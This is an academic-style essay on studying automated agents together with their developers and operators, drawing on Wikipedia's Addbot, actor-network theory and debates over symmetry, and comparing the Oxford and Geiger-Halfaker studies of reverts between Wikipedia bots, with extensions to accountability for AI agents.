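# The agent and its developer as one unit: the socio-technical assemblage view of automated agents

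## What it means to study a bot and its developer as one unit

A bot is a program that acts through its own online account. Wikipedia has had thousands of bots, which repair links, undo vandalism and post notices by following rules that a person wrote by hand. Researchers who study bots must choose a unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour a study describes, counts and explains. It can be the program alone, or the program together with the person who wrote it and keeps it running. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argued for the second option and called this unit the bot-developer assemblage. "Assemblage" is a term from social theory for a combination of unlike parts (people, code, rules, machines) that together produce an effect and that can be separated and recombined.

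The same choice now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to choose and carry out actions over many steps. More people are usually involved with an AI agent than with a Wikipedia bot, and nobody has written the rules it follows in advance. Both differences are relevant to whether a 2017 argument about Wikipedia still holds.

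### Addbot, March 2013

Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia, meaning that it returned pages to an earlier state. It removed links that dozens of other bots had maintained for years, and nobody stopped it. Researchers have often used the number of reverts to measure conflict, because editors who disagree about an article tend to undo each other's work. By that measure, Addbot was in a major conflict with the other bots.

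Geiger and Halfaker open their paper with this reading to reject it. The links at issue took readers to the same topic in another language, such as from "Japan" in English to "Japon" in French. Each page once stored its own hidden list of these links, which human editors and later bots kept up to date. The lists became redundant when Wikidata, a central database shared by the language editions, took over the job. On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, who ran Addbot and worked for the Berlin foundation Wikimedia Deutschland, asked the English Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group for permission to remove them. It was the 32nd task he had proposed for Addbot. His request explained that the bot would check whether Wikidata covered an article, find the links stored there and remove those links from the article's text. The group, a standing committee that reviews every proposed bot task, approved a full-scale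 run within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing the approvals and where and when the bot would operate.

The planning also covered the bots on the other side of the supposed fight. Under a guideline in Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a public discussion held before the change, bots that maintained such links were not to restore any that had been removed, and organisers would try to contact the bots' operators beforehand. On Wikipedia's *Talk:Wikidata/Archive 1*, an editor recalls that the only problem people foresaw with the removals was that so many edits would flood the watchlists editors use to follow changes.

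The count is 146,614 whether a researcher studies the bot alone or together with its developer. But a researcher who takes Shoreland and his approvals into account can see that it measures how much redundant text one planned job removed. Addbot is a favourable example for Geiger and Halfaker, and a single case cannot show how often researchers would misread logs in this way. Geiger and Halfaker also describe real conflicts between bots.

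### Three claims that travel together

Geiger and Halfaker write that bots are "inextricably linked to their developers". They point to the names: Cyde runs CydeBot, Xqt runs Xqbot, and Shoreland's username is Addshore. Besides writing code, developers propose tasks, argue that existing policy allows those tasks, answer complaints, fix bugs and negotiate with the developers of similar bots. Wikipedia may block a bot if its developer neglects this work. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that researchers should study automated agents and their developers or operators "as a single unit, rather than in isolation".

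That advice is a methodological claim about evidence. A study of what a bot does should also cover what its developer meant it to do, what permission it had and how its operator responded when something went wrong. The support for this is practical, since Addbot's log alone could easily lead a researcher to a false description, which Shoreland's request corrects.

A related claim is ontological, about what kind of thing does the acting. It holds that the capacity to act arises from people and things in combination and that neither has it alone, an idea known as heterogeneous agency. Shoreland could hardly have cleared that many pages by hand in twenty days, and the code could not have cleared any without an approved account and someone to start it, so the removals should be attributed to the two together. Geiger and Halfaker take the idea from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which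 studies how people work together through computers, and from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Its best-known form in STS is actor-network theory.

The normative claim is about who is responsible for the result. One version holds the bot and its developer responsible together, and another places the responsibility on the developer. Geiger and Halfaker's wording fits the second, since their assemblage includes a developer "who is responsible for operating the bot" in line with Wikipedia's policies.

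These claims appear within a few sentences of each other in their discussion, but a reader can accept some and reject others. Someone who regards Addbot as a tool rather than an agent still has good reason to read Shoreland's request before describing what the tool was doing. Air accident investigators read maintenance records without supposing that an aircraft and its mechanic form a joint agent. The request also doesn't settle questions of blame. If Addbot had damaged thousands of pages, the file would show what Shoreland proposed and who approved it, but readers could still disagree about whether he, the approvals group or the wider community that wanted the links gone should answer for the damage. The ontological claim lends some support to the methodological one, because a study of half an agent will probably miss something, but the methodological claim does not support the ontological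 one.

Some people also accept the normative claim but reject the ontological one. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, argues that bots cannot consent and so cannot be agents in the legal sense, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. On this view, bots are tools, and whatever a bot does counts as an act of whoever deploys it, much as a construction worker is responsible for what their hammer hits. This argument relies on the premise that bots do only what their deployers program them to do, which is much truer of Addbot than of a language model. The paper also argues that even if the law did recognise bots as agents, their acts would still bind the deployer as principal. If that is right, the deployer is liable whether or not bots are legal agents.

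Researchers can hold people responsible for a machine's actions and still study the machine on its own. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a science of intelligent machines as "a class of actors", but added that this did not imply the machines had independent agency or moral responsibility. The paper compares them to a dog that bites. The owner is responsible, but studying how dogs behave is still useful for predicting bites.

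### Who stands behind an AI agent

The developer is whoever writes a bot's code or trains an agent's model. The operator is whoever starts the bot or agent, configures it and can stop it. On Wikipedia one person usually does both jobs, and policy requires that person to respond when other editors raise concerns. But many of the bots that repair redirects run identical code from pywikibot, a shared open-source framework, under different operators, so the person responsible for a bot may not have written the code that makes the repairs.

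With AI agents the jobs usually fall to different parties.

| Role | What this party decides | Addbot | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the program selects its next action | Shoreland | A company that trains models |
| Author of the agent framework | Which tools, memory and standing prompts surround the model | No separate role | The model company, another firm or an open-source project |
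| Operator | Configuration, starting and stopping | Shoreland | A business or a private person |
| User | The particular task | No separate role | Anyone who gives the agent work, often the operator |
| Platform | What the agent may do in the place where it acts | Wikipedia, through its approvals group and administrators | Websites and services that may have no dealings with the other parties |

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all of them relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The agents differed more in who controlled the rest of the system. OpenAI controls both the model and the framework of its ChatGPT Agent and can partly see how people use it, which is fairly close to the Wikipedia pattern. Breeze, a product of the business software company HubSpot, is further from that pattern. OpenAI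 supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and a business customer defines the agent by filling in a template. A change in a database can then trigger the agent with no person involved. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of platform and customer, neither of whom fully controls or can see what the other contributed. They also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent, so the customer only partly meets the definition of an operator. They warn that across such chains "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

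A researcher applying Geiger and Halfaker's advice to a Breeze agent would therefore have to decide which people to include. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) offers one answer, defining the system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H is the harness (the framework of prompts, memory, tools and credentials around the model), E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The unit is this wide because a change in the available commands, or in how the agent receives feedback, can alter results while the model stays the same.

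The formula includes the person who delegates, the model and the harness, but not the people who trained the model or wrote the harness, whereas Geiger and Halfaker's unit has the developer at its centre. The formula also deliberately leaves affected people out of U, because they may bear the consequences without having delegated anything and so need separate channels for notice, objection and remedy. For Addbot, those people would include the maintainers of the other bots and the editors with crowded watchlists. Wikipedia's approval process gave them such a channel, but a stranger who encounters a Breeze agent may have none.

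Other proposals include even more in the unit. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) treats agents as part of how an organisation gets its work done, where one agent's plan can structure everyone's task and another's critique can set the standard for a decision. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), the collective outcomes of networks of people and machines do not follow from the behaviour of either alone. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta (2026) counts data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms among the things that jointly produce an agent's behaviour. That is probably true, but it gives a researcher little idea of what to include. A workable boundary depends on the difference that needs explaining. If two owners run the same model in the same framework and their agents behave differently, the owners' instructions are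 the first place to look, and the model company matters less. If agents with many unrelated owners all make the same mistake, the company is a more likely explanation.

### Studying the agent by itself

The alternative is to treat the agent as an autonomous actor and observe what it does. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) did this in *Even good bots fight*, the study that Geiger and Halfaker set out to correct. They defined a bot as a program that is "persistent, autonomous, and reactive", and looked for disagreement between Wikipedia's bots by counting reverts. They also acknowledged that there is "a human designer behind every bot". They chose reverts so that they could study the whole encyclopedia at once. Software can find a revert in any language, with no knowledge of the topic, by checking whether a page has returned to an earlier version.

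Studying the machine alone also needs no cooperation from anyone. As Rahwan and colleagues point out, companies keep much of their code and training data secret, and outsiders can often observe only a system's inputs and outputs. Even access to the code may not help much, because a complex system's code can be a poor guide to its output. Rahwan and colleagues accept that nobody can fully understand an algorithm apart from its social surroundings, and they include groups of humans and machines among the things to study. They therefore disagree with Geiger and Halfaker less than the labels suggest. But they think studying the machine alone can be worth doing, which Geiger and Halfaker doubt, at least for Wikipedia's bots.

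Language models have strengthened the case for the rival choice. Shoreland's request gave a nearly complete account of what Addbot would do, because he had fixed its rules. No such document exists for an agent that works out its own steps. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposes examining what agents do as well as what their designers intended. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers must observe agents, alter their surroundings and interpret how their actions change. In their example, two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and researchers could not tell them apart from the outcomes alone. Geiger and Halfaker make a similar complaint about reverts, because the same kind of log entry can come from a quarrel or from routine upkeep. They look for the missing information among the people involved, whereas Cherep and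 colleagues study the agent's sequence of actions.

An experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) takes the approach about as far as it will go. The researchers left 13 agents, all called Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with prompts that named no particular objective. They then catalogued what the agents did, as ethologists do with an unfamiliar species, using records of the simulated world, the agents' transcripts and the memory files the agents wrote. All 13 started from identical conditions, so differences in instructions cannot explain differences between the runs. The agent is therefore a sensible unit for studying those differences. But people built the island, wrote the prompts and picked the software, and the design holds those choices constant, so the experiment cannot measure how much they matter.

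Including the people also makes the research harder. Geiger and Halfaker had each volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it, and they could trace a single edit to a public request for approval with a name on it. Few places where AI agents act keep such records. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and only seven published the stable technical identifiers that let a website recognise them. A site owner who notices odd behaviour from one of the others may be unable to tell which product it was, let alone who was running it.

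## Theories of agency shared between people and things

Geiger and Halfaker devote one sentence to the theory behind their unit. They write that researchers in and around CSCW have long treated agency as something that people and technology construct together, and they cite a 1986 paper about scallops, a 1992 paper about technology in organisations and a 1999 book about classification. All three works reject the idea that people simply act on passive equipment. But only the paper about scallops argues that researchers should describe people and things in the same terms. Sociologists have disagreed about that requirement for decades, and a study of bots may not need it.

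### Scallops, software tools and categories

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Michel Callon (1986), a French sociologist and one of the founders of actor-network theory, used a project by three marine researchers to show how a few people come to speak for a great many others, human and nonhuman. By the early 1970s the scallops of Brest, in Brittany, had nearly disappeared, and catches in St Brieuc Bay were falling. The researchers had seen a remedy in Japan, where growers hung netted bags in the sea. Scallop larvae attached themselves to a support inside the bags and grew there, out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the larvae of the French species would do the same.

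Callon calls the process translation and divides it into four overlapping stages. In problematisation, the researchers defined the problem so that everyone needed them. The fishermen wanted a lasting income, other scientists wanted to understand the species, and the scallops, in his telling, wanted to survive. All of them first needed to know whether the larvae attach themselves. Interessement means placing something between an ally and rival influences. The bags protected the larvae from starfish, currents and dredges, while the researchers met the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the falling stock.

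Enrolment is the bargaining through which each party takes on its role. The researchers compared depths, currents and materials to find where larvae attached and grew best. Fellow scientists accepted the numbers provided the researchers credited earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion. In mobilisation, a few members come to represent each group. The three researchers spoke for all the scallops in the bay through about a hundred larvae, for the fishermen through some delegates, and for the specialists through the colleagues at a meeting in Brest in November 1974.

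In later years the researchers' nets stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve fishermen dredged the protected ground where scallops from the first experiment were growing. Callon calls both events "dissidence" by the researchers' allies. He uses the same word for both because he follows a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires an observer to describe people and nature in a single vocabulary, even when the story moves from technical matters to social ones. He leaves the choice of vocabulary open and says that his own account is no more or less valid than others. The rule therefore governs how an observer writes and does not commit Callon to the view that scallops hold opinions.

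His idea of the spokesman fits bots well. A developer who asks Wikipedia's approvals group for permission says what the bot will do, and the group normally reviews a limited trial run before it approves the full task. The trial edits represent all later edits, much as the hundred larvae represented the scallops in the bay. If the bot later does something else, the developer's account of it turns out to be wrong, much as the researchers' account of the scallops did when their nets came up empty.

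Orlikowski (1992), in *The Duality of Technology*, drew on the study of organisations to argue that people and technology shape each other. Some earlier researchers had treated technology as an outside force with predictable effects on a firm, such as making it more centralised. Others had treated it as the product of managers' choices or workers' interpretations. Orlikowski thought each view was only partly right. She discusses Stephen Barley's study of similar scanning equipment in different organisations. The equipment changed staff roles, but the organisations responded to it differently. She objects that Barley treats the machines themselves as fixed, whereas people keep altering information technology as they use it.

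Orlikowski's model adapts the sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration. Giddens held that rules and resources enable and limit what people do, and that they last only because people keep drawing on them. She applied this in a field study of a software consulting firm whose tools standardised how staff built systems. People had made the tools, and by using them every day the consultants kept the firm's standard methods in force.

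Influence therefore runs both ways, but Orlikowski does not treat people and technology as alike. In Giddens's theory, people understand and monitor their actions as they act, and Orlikowski does not extend that ability to software. She also limits "technology" to hardware and software, because earlier writers had stretched the term to include tasks, techniques and knowledge and so could not ask how a machine and its users affect each other. Similarly, a researcher who completely merges a bot with its developer can't ask how the bot affected the developer's work or how the developer affected the bot. Geiger and Halfaker avoid this problem in practice by describing the code and the person separately and then relating them.

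In the third work, *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that people don't notice classifications until one gets in their way, for instance when they stand in an airport immigration queue without the right passport. Every category, they write, favours one point of view and silences another. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness until gay and lesbian campaigners lobbied them to stop. When people who identified as multiracial campaigned to be able to choose more than one race in US government statistics, many civil rights groups opposed them, fearing the loss of distinctions that mattered for policy. People make categories and can change them, even though a category can go on sorting people long after the committee that wrote it has disbanded.

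Wikipedia has categories of this kind for bots. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) explains that once an account is labeled "bot", its edits drop out of the lists of recent changes that editors check. The label changes how much a program can do before anyone notices, without changing its code. "Revert" is also a category, and software applies it whether or not anybody objected to the earlier edit. A researcher following Bowker and Star would ask who defined the label and what it leaves out, which is close to what Geiger and Halfaker did with Addbot.

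### Speed bumps, guns and stirrups

Bruno Latour, who developed actor-network theory alongside Callon, supplied the example that Geiger applied to bots six years before the paper with Halfaker. A neighbourhood that wants drivers to slow down can post a police officer or build a speed bump. Latour calls the second choice delegation, meaning that people hand a task to a device, and the task changes in the process. An officer can wave an ambulance through, but the bump slows it like any other vehicle. Drivers cannot argue with the bump, but residents can lobby the public works department, which may be easier to persuade than the police. For Latour the bump is "full of engineers and chancellors and lawmakers", so a researcher who starts by studying the device soon has to study the people involved.

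Geiger argued against scholars who saw bots as equipment that lets Wikipedia editors do the same work faster, as a radar gun does for a traffic officer. If they were right, replacing a person with a bot should change only the speed and quantity of the work. But when HagermanBot began signing every unsigned comment immediately, some editors objected, though they had accepted the same correction when other people made it occasionally. This is good evidence that delegating the task to a bot changed the task, but it doesn't show that the bot was an actor in any richer sense.

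Latour's other well-known example, in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), is the American gun debate. One side holds that guns kill people, the other that people kill people. Latour rejects both views because each assumes that the person and the gun are unchanged by being combined. Someone who meant only to hurt a rival may end up killing him because he has a gun in his hand. The gun also changes, from an object in a drawer to a weapon aimed at somebody. Latour concludes that the actor is the combination, a "citizen-gun", and that its parts share responsibility for what it does. This is a reasonable account of causes but a much less convincing account of blame, since only the person can understand or answer an accusation.

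The word "assemblage" is the English translation of *agencement*, meaning an arrangement or layout, which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). One of their examples is the stirrup, which let a rider put the horse's weight behind a lance. Horse, rider and stirrup together made new weapons practical, and the combination was itself part of a feudal system of land and military service. On this view, studying the stirrup alone would reveal little about what it did.

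Manuel DeLanda, in *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006), turned the idea into a more exact theory. The parts of an assemblage have what he calls relations of exteriority, meaning that a part can move to another assemblage without being destroyed. What the part can do depends on what it joins. A knife stays sharp in a drawer, but it can cut only when there is something to cut. The whole also has properties that none of its parts has alone.

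Much of DeLanda's definition of an assemblage suits Wikipedia. Many operators run the same pywikibot code, so it is part of many different assemblages. But the definition fits poorly with Geiger and Halfaker's statement that bots are "inextricably linked" to their developers. In DeLanda's theory, the parts of an assemblage can always be separated, and a bot can pass to somebody else when its owner retires. Geiger and Halfaker cite neither DeLanda nor Deleuze and Guattari, and their point doesn't depend on a permanent bond. They need only show that researchers will misread a bot's edits if they ignore the person running it at the time.

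### The dispute over symmetry

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox, came to the question by watching people fail to use a photocopier. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a machine with a built-in help system. The users talked through their difficulties aloud, but the machine had access to much less of what was going on, because it could register only actions like pressing a button or opening a cover. When the users made a mistake it could not detect, it showed an instruction meant for a different situation, and they took this as a response to what they had just done.

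Suchman later argued, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), that no fixed line separates humans from machines. People draw the line in practice, through design, demonstrations and ways of talking, and they could draw it elsewhere. Unlike Callon, she did not conclude that the two sides are symmetrical. In her account, people put together the arrangements of humans and machines, even though those arrangements then shape them. Suchman and Orlikowski both accept that people and machines form each other, but reject the idea that they contribute in the same way.

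The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked symmetry in *Epistemological chicken* (1992), asking how a sociologist could know what scallops had done. They argued that Callon was either making it up or taking the marine researchers' word for it, which handed authority back to the scientists whose claims he was meant to examine. Collins and Yearley belonged to a tradition that explained scientific beliefs by social causes alone. Collins's rule, quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, was to treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". From that standpoint, including the scallops in the explanation looked like a step backward.

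Callon's text supports much of this. His details about tides and parasites come from the researchers' reports. When the nets stay empty, he lists the researchers' explanations, such as water temperature and predators, and notes that the interpretation is theirs. The larvae's "dissidence" is his own figure of speech. It is hard to find a statement about the scallops in his paper that is neither taken from the researchers nor a figure of speech.

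In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) replied that their critics, Collins and Yearley, had created their own problem by assuming that every explanation must appeal either to nature or to society, so that any credit given to a scallop had to be taken from society. Callon had refused to start from that division. In his paper, he treats the boundary between natural and social events as something that emerges from the story, and he is as sceptical about what "the fishermen" want as about what the scallops do. The reply does answer the charge of going back to an older faith in science, but it does not resolve the practical difficulty, because Callon still had no account of the larvae independent of the researchers.

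The difficulty is much smaller for Wikipedia's bots. The site publishes every edit, and many developers publish their code, so a researcher can check a developer's account of a bot against what the bot did. Some of the difficulty returns with language models, because outsiders often have only the company's explanation or a guess about what in an agent's training led to its behaviour.

Another objection is that things have no intentions. In the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, an event is a person's action only if the person did it intentionally under some description. Spilling coffee can be my action if I meant to spill it but thought it was tea. No description of a speed bump's effects makes them intentional. Latour replied, in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), that anything that makes a difference to what happens is an actor. The two definitions are compatible, since a speed bump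 can be an actor in Latour's sense and not in Davidson's. But Latour's definition also counts a rockfall that blocks a road as an actor, so the word no longer picks out the things for which somebody could give reasons.

### Where a network ends

Addbot's removals depended on Shoreland and the approvals group, but also on the programmers who built Wikidata, the editors who had typed in the first links, and the company that supplied the servers with electricity. If an actor is anything that makes a difference, all of these are actors, and a researcher using actor-network theory has no obvious reason to stop adding more.

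Callon set the boundary of his study by following his subjects, including only actors that the three researchers had themselves invoked. But a boundary set this way depends on whom the observer chooses to follow. Susan Leigh Star, the co-author of *Sorting Things Out*, made this point in 1991 with the example of her onion allergy. A fast-food chain served most customers its standard burger quickly, but she had a long wait when she ordered one without onions. A study that followed the chain's managers would probably have recorded a smoothly running network and missed her. Similarly, a researcher who starts with Shoreland's request will encounter the approvals group first, while one who starts with an editor whose watchlist filled up with Addbot's edits may describe the bot as a nuisance.

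In *Cutting the Network* (1996), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern argued that networks may have no natural edge, but that people cut them all the time, often by claiming ownership. She cites the discovery of the hepatitis C virus, where a scientific article listed some forty names and the patent application listed six. The scientists left off the application had still contributed to the discovery.

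Wikipedia's bot policy makes a cut of this kind by requiring the operator, out of all the people behind a bot's edits, to respond to complaints. Geiger and Halfaker's unit has nearly the same boundary, which helps to explain why it works so well on Wikipedia. The policy is also a reason to doubt that the boundary will transfer to settings where no institution has named one person to answer for an agent. Researchers in those settings have to make the cut themselves and defend it.

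### How much symmetry the bot-developer unit needs

Full symmetry would require a researcher to describe Addbot and Shoreland as actors of the same kind. Everything Geiger and Halfaker say about Addbot is compatible with the weaker claim that Addbot and Shoreland each change what the other can do.

Geiger and Halfaker's own description is lopsided, because only the human half of the assemblage negotiates with other editors. This imbalance is useful because it helps a researcher distinguish what a person intended from what a program did. That distinction is needed to explain a case they studied, in which a bug set AnomieBot and CyberBot II against each other over article references. The two developers had no quarrel, and the one whose bot was at fault soon repaired it. Callon's single vocabulary for people and things would make the distinction harder to state, because "dissidence" would cover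 both a faulty program and a developer who had changed his mind.

Symmetry can still serve as a working habit. An observer who follows it asks what would have happened without each part before deciding that the human caused the result. The habit is probably more useful with AI agents than with Addbot, because an AI agent may take steps that neither its developer nor its operator chose.

The weaker claim is too broad, because almost every tool satisfies it. A hammer changes what a carpenter can do, but that alone is no reason to study the two as one unit. Bots differ from hammers in ways that matter for research. They keep working while their operators are asleep, they appear in the records under their own names, and other people's responses to them go to a human who may not appear in those records at all. Researchers can therefore easily leave the person out, which leads to serious errors.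 The case for treating the bot and the person as one unit rests more on avoiding these errors than on any general theory of agency.

### Agency as something people ascribe

In November 2006, a Wikipedia administrator known as Tawker entered AntiVandalBot, a program he operated to remove vandalism, in the election for the Arbitration Committee, the site's highest court. The bot met the requirement of 1,000 edits. Its statement to voters included the line "I am only lines of code" and promised that its overseers would deal with any concerns. Tawker denied that he was acting through the bot. When another editor deleted the statement, he had the bot restore it as though the deletion were vandalism. According to Geiger, some editors played along and others were annoyed. They disagreed over whether to treat the program as a candidate, and examining its code more closely would not have settled the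 question.

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) hold that all agency is a status that people confer on one another, and sometimes on machines, as they interact, rather than a property located inside an individual. On their view, agency makes no sense apart from accountability. They build on Suchman and Jutta Weber, who argued in a 2016 essay on autonomous weapons that autonomy is an effect of how people talk about machines and work with them. They also cite an experiment with ChatGPT in which some participants regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not.

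To show how far AI research departs from this, Timaite and Castelle scored six definitions of an agent from the 1990s for flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it for a purpose and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers whether others can judge the agent and whether it has entitlements and obligations. Five of the six placed agency wholly in the individual system and included no accountability. The exception came from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a multi-agent systems researcher, who thought an agent might owe a favour to another that had helped it.

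Their practical worry is that if the public comes to see AI models as agents, responsibility for harm may shift from the companies that make the models to the models themselves. They argue that companies therefore have a potential incentive to encourage this view. They make a related criticism of actor-network theory, following the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people with power. Latour wanted his speed bump example to direct readers' attention to the engineers, but by Casper's argument, the same way of talking can leave readers thinking only about the bump.

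The incentive is plausible, but the public may not be easy to persuade. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite experiments suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

The rival accounts treat agency as a capacity of the individual system. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Tsvetkova and colleagues used a narrower definition, requiring bots to make and carry out decisions "without human intervention". More recent writers treat agency as a matter of degree. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 of "increasingly agentic" systems, and an OpenAI paper from the same year used the word "agenticness". These accounts let researchers compare systems without relying on people's opinions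 of them. For example, whether a system can finish a long task unsupervised does not depend on whether its user considers it an agent.

Timaite and Castelle call the idea of a measurable, increasing agency nonsensical. That seems too strong, because their own category of flexibility describes what a system can do, and systems differ in this. Their theory also makes it hard to say that anyone is wrong about what counts as an agent. They accept that language models are agents for the researchers who treat them as agents, so they cannot object that those researchers misdescribe the models. They can still object that treating models as agents lets companies avoid too much responsibility, but this objection would hold even if agency were a real capacity.

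Some of Timaite and Castelle's other evidence fits chatbots better than today's AI agents. They suggest that blaming a model would be strange because it stops learning after training. They also cite the anthropologist Paul Kockelman's view that language models have access to the words around a word but barely to the world those words describe, though he limited this claim to models without external software. An AI agent reads the results of its own commands, and many agents keep memory files, so a reprimand can affect what they do next. But an agent still has no money to pay for damage. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholarship concluding that existing rules that make one party liable for another's acts still apply.

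The two kinds of theory are thus useful for different questions. The first is how much a system can do unaided, which depends on its model and tools and can be measured. The second is who is accountable for what the system does. That depends on the people and institutions around it, and a more capable model does not by itself change who is accountable. Geiger and Halfaker's unit helps mainly with the second question. They start with a combination of person and code and look for the person in it, whereas Timaite and Castelle approach the same question by asking what status a community has given the machine.

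The routes lead to the same remedy. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license AI agents for limited purposes and to make someone accountable for them. They note that California has granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars. Wikipedia's approvals group has run a small system of this kind since 2004 and can also withdraw permission if the operator stops responding to complaints.

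## Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other? Two studies that chose different units

In February 2017, Tsvetkova and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute published figures suggesting that Wikipedia's bot approvals were failing to stop bots from interfering with each other. Over ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia had reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor had reverted other humans three times. Some pairs of bots had reverted each other for years. *Wired* and the BBC interviewed team member Taha Yasseri, and the technology press ran stories about "robot wars" on Wikipedia. That November, Geiger and Halfaker published a replication covering sixteen years of reverts and concluded that very few were fights.

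Both teams used Wikipedia's public edit history and detected reverts in the same way, so they disagree mainly about what a revert means. Geiger and Halfaker also use the replication as their main evidence for studying a bot and its developer together, though it supports that advice less directly than they suggest.

### Ten years of reverts

The Oxford team collected every edit to 13 language editions from January 2001 until 2010 or, for some languages, 2011. Their software gave each version of an article a hash, a short code that in practice matches another only if the two texts are identical. If a new version had the same hash as an older one, the edit had restored the old text.

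Tsvetkova and colleagues searched for account names containing "bot" and added the accounts on a Wikipedia status page, which gave them 6,627 possible bots. After checking those accounts' user pages, they kept 1,549 bots and linked each one to its human owner. They counted several bots with the same owner as one and left out reverts between a bot and its owner. Geiger and Halfaker criticise the study for separating bots from developers. Tsvetkova and colleagues did know who ran every bot, but they did not ask what those people had built the bots to do.

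For each pair of editors, i and j, the team drew a line that starts at zero, rises by one whenever i reverts j and falls by one whenever j reverts i. If rᵢ is the number of times i reverted j, and rⱼ the number of times j reverted i, they measured the line as follows:

- **Latency** is the average of log₁₀(Δt), where Δt is the number of seconds between one revert and the next.
- **Imbalance** is |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (rᵢ + rⱼ). It is 0 if both sides reverted equally often and 1 if only one side did.
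- **Reciprocity** is the number of times the reverting side changed, divided by rᵢ + rⱼ − 1. It is 1 if the two took strict turns.

Pairs of bots reverted each other more slowly than pairs of humans did. The typical gap between reverts was about a month for bots, while human gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the way bots crawl through articles in order and to Wikipedia's limits on how often a bot may edit. Bots were also much more likely than humans to revert each other back and forth. In human pairs, mostly one editor reverted the other and was not reverted in return.

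The team concluded that "benevolent bots that are designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement". They thought this was probably because people make Wikipedia bots individually and "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". Over the decade, the number of reverts between bots had risen and the share of pairs that reverted each other had not fallen. The team took this as a sign that owners were not getting quicker at spotting conflicts.

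Their paper is more careful than the headlines. Bots make far more edits than people, so the gap between 105 and 3 does not mean that bots fight more. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Portuguese bots reverted each other 185 times on average and German bots 24 times, but that difference disappeared once the team adjusted for how much the bots edited. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata took over that work in 2013, so the team believed the conflict had ended by the time they published.

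The Oxford team was less cautious in interviews. Yasseri told the news outlet Sputnik that "the main reason for conflicts is lack of central supervision of bots". In a June 2017 review for Wikipedia's own newspaper, Halfaker replied that the approvals group and its counterparts in other languages did supervise bots, and that Yasseri appeared not to have looked into them (*Wikipedia bots fight*, Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017). He also complained that nobody on the team had examined the content of the edits. The same month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member of the team, drew the general lesson that even good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration (*Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017). Wikipedia did have such rules, but counting reverts could not show whether they worked.

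### The same log, counted page by page

Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset because the Oxford data stopped around 2010 and lacked much of the information attached to each edit. They found 2,529 bots in the lists that Wikipedia's software keeps of accounts with current or former official bot status. They found another 3,993 in categories of bots that volunteers maintain on 154 language editions, for a total of 6,522. This approach catches bots whose names do not contain the word "bot", such as ArticleGrinder.

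They then looked for reverts between these accounts on the English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese editions up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945, of which 561,936 were in articles. The rest were on talk pages, administrators' request lists and other non-article pages. In each language, between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles reverted another bot.

The two researchers first looked at a few cases that the Oxford team had mentioned in interviews and found that some were clearly not conflicts. They then took two measurements across the whole dataset. One was the time between an edit and its revert. A revert after five minutes could easily be part of a conflict, but one after five years more likely means that a rule or a fact has changed. The median was 62 days across the seven languages and 138 days in English. In English it rose from 26 days in 2008 to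 299 in 2016, partly because bots were removing old links that Wikidata had made redundant.

The other measurement was how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same page. For 528,104 (93.9%) of the 561,936 reverts in articles, the bot whose edit was undone did not revert back. Another 25,528 were part of exchanges in which that bot reverted back once, and only 8,304 (about 1.5%) were part of longer exchanges.

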